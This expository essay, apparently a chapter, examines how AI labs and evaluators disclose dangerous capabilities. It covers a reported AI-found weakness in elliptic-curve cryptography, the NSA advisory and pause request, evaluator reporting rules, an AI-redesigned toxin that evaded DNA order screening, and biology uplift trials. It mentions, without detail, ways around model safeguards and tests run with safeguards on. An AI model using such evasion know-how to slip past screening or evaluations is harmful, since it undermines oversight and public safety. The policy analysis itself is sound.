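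Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the mathematics and had always been there, but NIST's post-quantum standards didn't have them. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

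The statement contains no hash commitment. One would have let the companies prove later what they knew in December without giving attackers anything useful. Readers had other reasons to believe the companies. Two competitors had reached similar results separately, the US government had confirmed that it received them, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery.

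### What outsiders worked out

Specialists started looking for the missing details within hours. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's wording with its earlier advice. He first reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum ones. He then looked at the list of algorithms that the NSA wanted readers to find in their systems. It includes elliptic curves, which let two computers agree on a secret key or sign a message, except for two large ones, P-384 and P-521. The NSA also still accepted RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, as a temporary solution. Valsorda concluded that the smaller 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. These two curves protect most connections that haven't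 yet moved to the new standards.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already named P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the same choices would have appeared in December with or without a new attack. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi similarly objected that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its recommendations ten years before. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, pointed to a January 1 deadline in the NSA's existing plan. That deadline might also explain some of the urgency, but it can't explain why the NSA mentioned AI companies.

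More hints followed. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), a blogger's timeline of the week, quotes an update in which Bruce Schneier passed on word from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. On December 3, Google's Chrome team announced that from March 15, 2027, it would stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. Google was one of the companies that had talked to the NSA about such research, so its engineers may have known more than they could say. By December 5, *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) was describing how vague talk had become specific over a couple of weeks.

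Replacing an algorithm reveals much less than fixing software does, because the new algorithm uses different mathematics and doesn't show what was wrong with the old one. Defenders still revealed some information, since the NSA had to name what people should replace and Chrome had to announce a date to protect its users.

SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, argued that AI had probably not made much progress on factoring, because the NSA still accepted RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, told people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. An administrator with old equipment might thus get conflicting expert advice on whether a long RSA key was a reasonable stopgap. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with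 keys?*, found that people had read the NSA's text as anything from "All cryptography is broken" to "Everything is fine".

The word "broken" caused some of this confusion. Cryptographers call a method broken when someone finds an attack that needs less work than its designers promised, even if nobody could ever carry it out. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. On a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second, an attack that needs 2^110 steps would take 41 million years, one that needs 2^80 would take two weeks, and one that needs 2^64 would take 18 seconds. P-256 would be broken in all three cases, but only the last two would matter to a bank. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which suggests that the attack needs few enough steps to worry governments but too many for criminals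 to carry out.

People who didn't know which case they were in sometimes acted as if it were the worst one. Bitcoin also depends on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Tsai quotes a report that within hours of the warning, 50 bitcoins were moved to safer addresses from each of four wallets untouched since the currency's first year. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wanted the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he thought NIST, rather than the NSA, should speak for the government.

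### The request to pause

Reports soon appeared that the government had tried to stop the research as well as its publication. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times article in which unnamed sources said the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to halt this work and leave anything further to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also describes a request and writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Soghoian, citing Reuters, describes a shutdown that the NSA had already imposed, along with proposed rules for future research. The companies' joint statement mentions neither a request nor a pause.

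int08h quotes a November 30 report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had similarly told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. His examples included factoring, the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, and lattice problems.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing the research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found the modern theory of cryptography, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems that people use, especially when defenders need time. But she argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many others have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. She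 co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest the article discloses. Anthropic and OpenAI, which also have an interest in continuing the research, cited her in their statement.

VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress of its own. Goldwasser's argument doesn't fully answer this concern, because a rival that steals a discovery has it immediately, when making it independently might have taken months or years. Two American companies found weaknesses separately within a short time, so a third laboratory could probably do so too, but both companies used unreleased models that were more advanced than any on sale.

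Her argument is stronger for the replacement standards. The government was telling everyone to move to these standards, which are based largely on lattices. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the advice because these methods are relatively new. If the laboratories with the strongest models stop studying lattices, the world could adopt the new standards without learning whether AI can break them too.

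The attack on HAWK in July showed how useful such tests can be. On November 30 Anthropic published another lattice result, a quantum attack on one class of lattices. Bellovin joked that it would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. Valsorda found the result reassuring because it suggested that the laboratories had examined the new standards and found nothing worse. A pause on all cryptographic research would have prevented that publication too.

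### What the bare announcement gave to rivals and defenders

The December statement was useful to governments and laboratories with strong models and a lot of computing power, but not to criminals who steal passwords. Only those governments and laboratories could hope to find the attack themselves. They learned that it exists, that AI can find it, and that at least two companies had found it. With Valsorda's analysis and Schneier's source, they also had a good idea where to look.

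Such a group could already estimate from the July results what a search might cost, although an attack on cryptography in use may be much harder to find than those were. It could also now truthfully tell its model that an attack exists, which could avoid the problem Anthropic had with AES, when the model stopped trying because it treated success as impossible. Knowing that an attack exists may save more time than any technical hint, and the companies couldn't have warned the public without revealing it.

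The announcement was worthwhile despite this drawback because defenders could act on it without knowing the method. Antivirus companies had needed a sample of Cabir to detect it, and PHP's developers had to see a working exploit before they agreed on a repair. This time a replacement was ready, since NIST had released the first post-quantum standards in 2024, but many organizations had put off adopting it. Hurst said of the disagreement with Valsorda that people didn't have to know which of them was right to know what to do.

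Some defenders did need more detail. int08h asks whether an attacker needs only a public key or also, for instance, many signatures from one device. If the attacker needs signatures, the maker of a device that is hard to update could protect it for a while by limiting how often it signs. Organizations that can't replace everything in 2027 also need to know how practical the attack is to decide what to do first. The companies could perhaps have answered both questions privately for the makers most affected, as they had evidently done for Cloudflare.

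Keeping the attack method secret protects signatures better than encrypted messages. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still accepts signatures of that kind, so a company that finishes replacing them before the attack becomes practical is safe from forgery. But a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them whenever an attack becomes available. If that happens in ten years and a company's secrets must last for fifteen, everything it sends with the old encryption until then is at risk. Switching in one year instead of five would give the spy four fewer years of messages. Bellovin wasn't worried about someone reading his shopping history in 75 years, but the NSA has secrets that it wants to keep for that long, and it can't protect the ones that other countries have already recorded.

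## How AI evaluators decide what to show

Anthropic and OpenAI could warn people about weak cryptography without revealing their methods, because replacement cryptography was ready. Evaluators, the people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, often find dangers that have no such simple fix. They work at AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent organizations, and some have begun to write rules for what to publish.

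### Why software's habits may not suit AI

OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their copy to show that withholding the original was pointless. One of them complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find a software flaw often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI was waiting several months.

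A month can be enough for a software flaw because the maker can often fix it in that time. To compare software with other fields, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers and defenders would have got the knowledge anyway and, if not, whether they could use it. They also ask how many people will start working on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

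Some fields do much worse than software on the last two points. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing plans for a uranium enrichment centrifuge in the 1960s would have been worse still, because it would have helped more countries build a bomb without helping anyone defend against one.

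Shevlane and Dafoe consider AI misuse that exploits social habits more like the master keys than like software. A program might detect a cloned voice on the telephone, for example, but using it would mean monitoring private calls and putting up with false alarms. The companies that would have to defend social media employ many AI researchers, so they may learn little from a publication that they couldn't have found out themselves.

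This reasoning gives different answers for different capabilities. Software makers can repair the flaws a model finds, although perhaps not fast enough, but there may be no vaccine for a dangerous virus that a model helps someone make. The comparison also concerns research that gives people a new technique. But a report that a model passed a test usually gives an attacker much less, since the attacker still needs the model and has to get it to do the task.

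### The argument for sharing more

In 2023 Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center housed an early independent team of AI evaluators. Christiano argued that year that such teams should share more of their test tasks, results, and accounts of what AI agents did well and badly, even if these revealed small improvements in how to build agents.

His main reason was that people take too few precautions when they underestimate a model. A company decides how well to protect a model from theft partly by estimating what a thief could do with it, and governments are more likely to act when they know what models can do. He also thought that the people advancing AI fastest would learn the least from published results, because they work with the models every day.

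Christiano accepted that impressive results attract investment and speed up AI. But he expected early investment to use up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that an extra day later, when models are dangerous and more people are working on safety, is worth at least two days now. If it is worth exactly two, the half day gained later offsets the day lost now, and the decision depends on the benefits of better understanding.

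Nobody has measured either number. If early investment builds chip factories and trains engineers, it could speed up later progress instead of slowing it, and the calculation would then weigh against sharing.

Another objection is that companies might compete for the top score on a published test of dangerous abilities, because it shows that their model is the most capable. Evaluators could publish only the best score on each task without naming the model, but then customers and regulators couldn't tell which model to worry about. Details of how a model succeeded also help rivals do the same, as with the messages Anthropic published about getting its model to keep working on AES.

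Sceptics add that a test can miss the real danger and falsely reassure people, and that accurate results are of little use without a plan for acting on them. Christiano was also mainly concerned with AI systems that escape human control, and said much less about criminals, who might read the same report that the government reads.

### Four sets of rules

Most rules now try to separate what the public needs from what an attacker could use. The Canadian AI Safety Institute makes openness the default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED). The institute wants evaluators to publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model, the uncertainty in the results, and any ties to the developer. They should withhold dangerous questions and answers, and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. Governments and oversight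 bodies may see more, and the developer may need all the details to fix the model.

The institute also gives a reason for secrecy that exploit writers never had. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they were trained on the answers. Evaluators can withhold some questions and compare a model's scores on the public and secret ones. The institute warns that they must withhold a large share of the test to reduce this problem substantially.

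AI developers are more cautious about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, based on discussions among the industry group's members and other experts, recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. The public would get the research question, the general method, the main findings and their limits. Trusted government agencies, researchers and other developers would also see detailed methods and full attack scenarios. Specific weaknesses in a model would go only to those who need to act on them. The group would allow wider sharing after a fix or a set period. Its example is 12 months, much longer than the 90 days common in software.

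Under these tiers, developers can describe a test fairly openly if the model lacks a dangerous ability, but they may publish little beyond an overall level of risk if the model has it. This protects the method, but the public gets the least evidence for the most alarming findings. If developers do this consistently, outsiders may also learn to read a short report as a sign of danger.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist of 28 items for reporting question-and-answer tests on chemistry and biology. For instance, a developer should include at least one sample question but may black out the name of a virus. A developer may leave out other sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. The checklist grades how well a developer describes its tests, so an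 honest account of a bad test could get full marks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published that spring, before the checklist existed. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and none met the other seven. No company gave a sample question or said what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

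Missing detail can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test with one correct answer per question. When the test's developers later used a harder format, in which a model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

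*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting what researchers can claim from evidence they keep secret. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, authors who say that an advanced model is safe enough would have to publish everything needed to repeat the test, if they can do so safely. Otherwise they would show the material to a confidential panel, which would publish a statement on whether the evidence is adequate. Authors who couldn't show it even to the panel could still mention the result, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

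| Rules | What evaluators publish | What they restrict | Who may check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian guidance | Purpose, method, model, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | Dangerous questions, ways around safeguards, part of the test | Governments, oversight bodies, the developer |
| Industry tiers for biology | General method, main findings, limits | Detailed methods and attack scenarios, specific weaknesses | Trusted networks, but only those who must act for specific weaknesses |
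| STREAM checklist | Up to 28 items about a test | Sensitive details within those items | An independent body that signs a statement |
| NeurIPS proposal | Everything needed to repeat the test, where safe | Material too risky to release | A panel of five to seven academics and government institute staff |

The NeurIPS panel could judge evidence before it becomes public, whereas the hash commitments Anthropic published for Mythos Preview only let readers confirm later that a document hasn't changed. But the panel would start by reviewing at most five papers per conference. Few people are qualified to sit on it, and many of them have worked with the companies, so members would have to step aside if they had collaborated with a paper's authors in the previous five years.

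Companies could also avoid the panel by publishing on their own websites, where they already put most of their safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That is plausible for a research paper, but a company launching a product has less reason to wait for a panel.

### A warning about DNA screening

One group of researchers followed a similar process before most of these rules existed. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order against known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to redesign a known toxin so that its sequence looked different. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all the sequences passed the screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead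 of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

The team kept the finding private and worked with the companies on a fix. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical thing. Defenders therefore had a limited number of companies to reach, and those companies could update their screening software. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a solution existed and was fairly easy to spread, although the danger was biological.

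The journal *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann and colleagues, on October 2, 2025, about two years after the workshop. By then the team had deployed its updated screening methods. The paper explains the weakness and the repair but leaves out the most sensitive data and code. Researchers who need them apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, which asks who they are and what they plan to do. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is.

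Two years is a long embargo for software, and anyone with similar design tools could have found the same weakness in the meantime. The secret was easier to keep than PHP's because far fewer organizations had to know it. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, the repair greatly improved the companies' ability to catch altered sequences. It can't protect against orders placed with companies that don't screen or haven't installed it.

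### What an uplift trial measures

Before evaluators decide how much to reveal about a capability, they need to know whether it would help anyone. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define a model's uplift as a ratio:

uplift = people's performance with the model ÷ their performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model makes no difference. The comparison group should be able to search the internet, because a criminal could. If nobody in that group succeeds but somebody with the model does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues want such a result to get the closest scrutiny.

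In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In summer 2025 they randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group, of 77 people, could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The judges didn't know which group had produced each result.

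Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The uplift was therefore 0.79, but a difference of one person could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

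Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to rule out a moderate effect on them. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and many participants used them poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

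AI seems to help more with work that people do entirely on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives the study's size as 57 novices. It also lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants, which found at most a mild effect, and Anthropic's uplift figures of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The tasks and scoring differed, so these numbers don't form a trend.

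A developer may also want to know what its model adds beyond the models people already have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares an early version of its Beam model with the existing Kimi K3. Twenty people each wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The company found no statistically significant difference and concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial was too small to show that. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers set a limit for harmful uplift in advance and call a model safe only if the data show that its effect is below the limit.

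These trials measure how much a model helps people, but a publication could help them much more or much less. To measure a publication's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same model and give only one group an evaluation report. If 6% of people succeed with the internet alone, 9% with the model, and 9.9% with the model and the report, the model's uplift is 1.5 and the report's is 1.1.

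Even this trial would miss people who attempt an attack only because they read about it. Researchers recruit the trial's participants, so they can't observe who would choose to attempt a real attack. If 1,000 people attempt an attack and each has a 1% chance of success, about ten succeed. A report that teaches attackers nothing but prompts another 1,000 equally skilled people to try would double the expected number of successful attacks. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an attention hazard.

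### Whether attackers have used an evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports on biological tests could increase the risks the tests are meant to measure, but it cites no case of an attacker using one. ISED also recommends withholding details, and it gives no example of misuse either. Their recommendations are therefore based on what attackers could do with a report, whereas the case against publishing ready-made exploits is based partly on attacks that happened.

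Two guidance documents give no examples of evaluations helping attackers, but this is weak evidence that they don't. Litchfield recognized his own code in Slammer, and researchers could probably recognize PromptLock's instructions if someone copied them. But if an attacker reads that a model is good at finding a certain kind of flaw and then asks it to find one, there is no copied material for an investigator to recognize.

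Evaluators could get better evidence from the companies that run the models. A company could check whether more customers ask for help with a dangerous task in the weeks after a report describes it, and whether they use the report's wording. This wouldn't work for models that people run on their own computers. Some of the added requests would come from journalists and researchers trying to repeat the result.

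### What evaluators gain

Hobbyists gained a reputation by being the first to infect a new kind of machine. Evaluators can gain funding and influence as well as a reputation. In a call for new tests, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, complained that almost no existing tests measured progress towards extreme capabilities. *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting* quotes its hope that high scores on the new tests would persuade a sceptical expert. An evaluator who produces such a score gives the funder what it wanted, though the harder tests it asked for also make it easier to show that a model can't yet do something. Open Philanthropy says it made a later call because governments and companies were making commitments that depend on accurate evaluations.

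Companies have reasons to favor both reassuring and alarming results. A reassuring result lets them release a model, and an alarming one advertises how powerful it is, as critics said of Mythos Preview. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a company can make a model look less dangerous by testing it only with its safeguards on. If someone later finds a way around the safeguards, the published result no longer describes what the model will do.

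The people who write the rules have interests too. ISED suggests that government institutes like Canada's are well suited to keeping the secret tests, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, names itself as an example of a network through which developers could share theirs. All three people who compared the companies' reports with the STREAM checklist had helped write it, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The Forum also helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized its publication.

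That trial shows how researchers can limit the effect of such interests. Before the trial began, they registered a plan that named completion of the core tasks as the main result, and they reported that result first even though it showed no benefit from AI. They lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial, but they didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the change to favour either side.

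A company that registers a plan doesn't have to publish the result, so it could quietly drop a trial whose result it disliked. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government institutes keep a secure register of planned trials, with the dangerous details hidden from the public. An institute would then at least know which trials a company had started and never reported.
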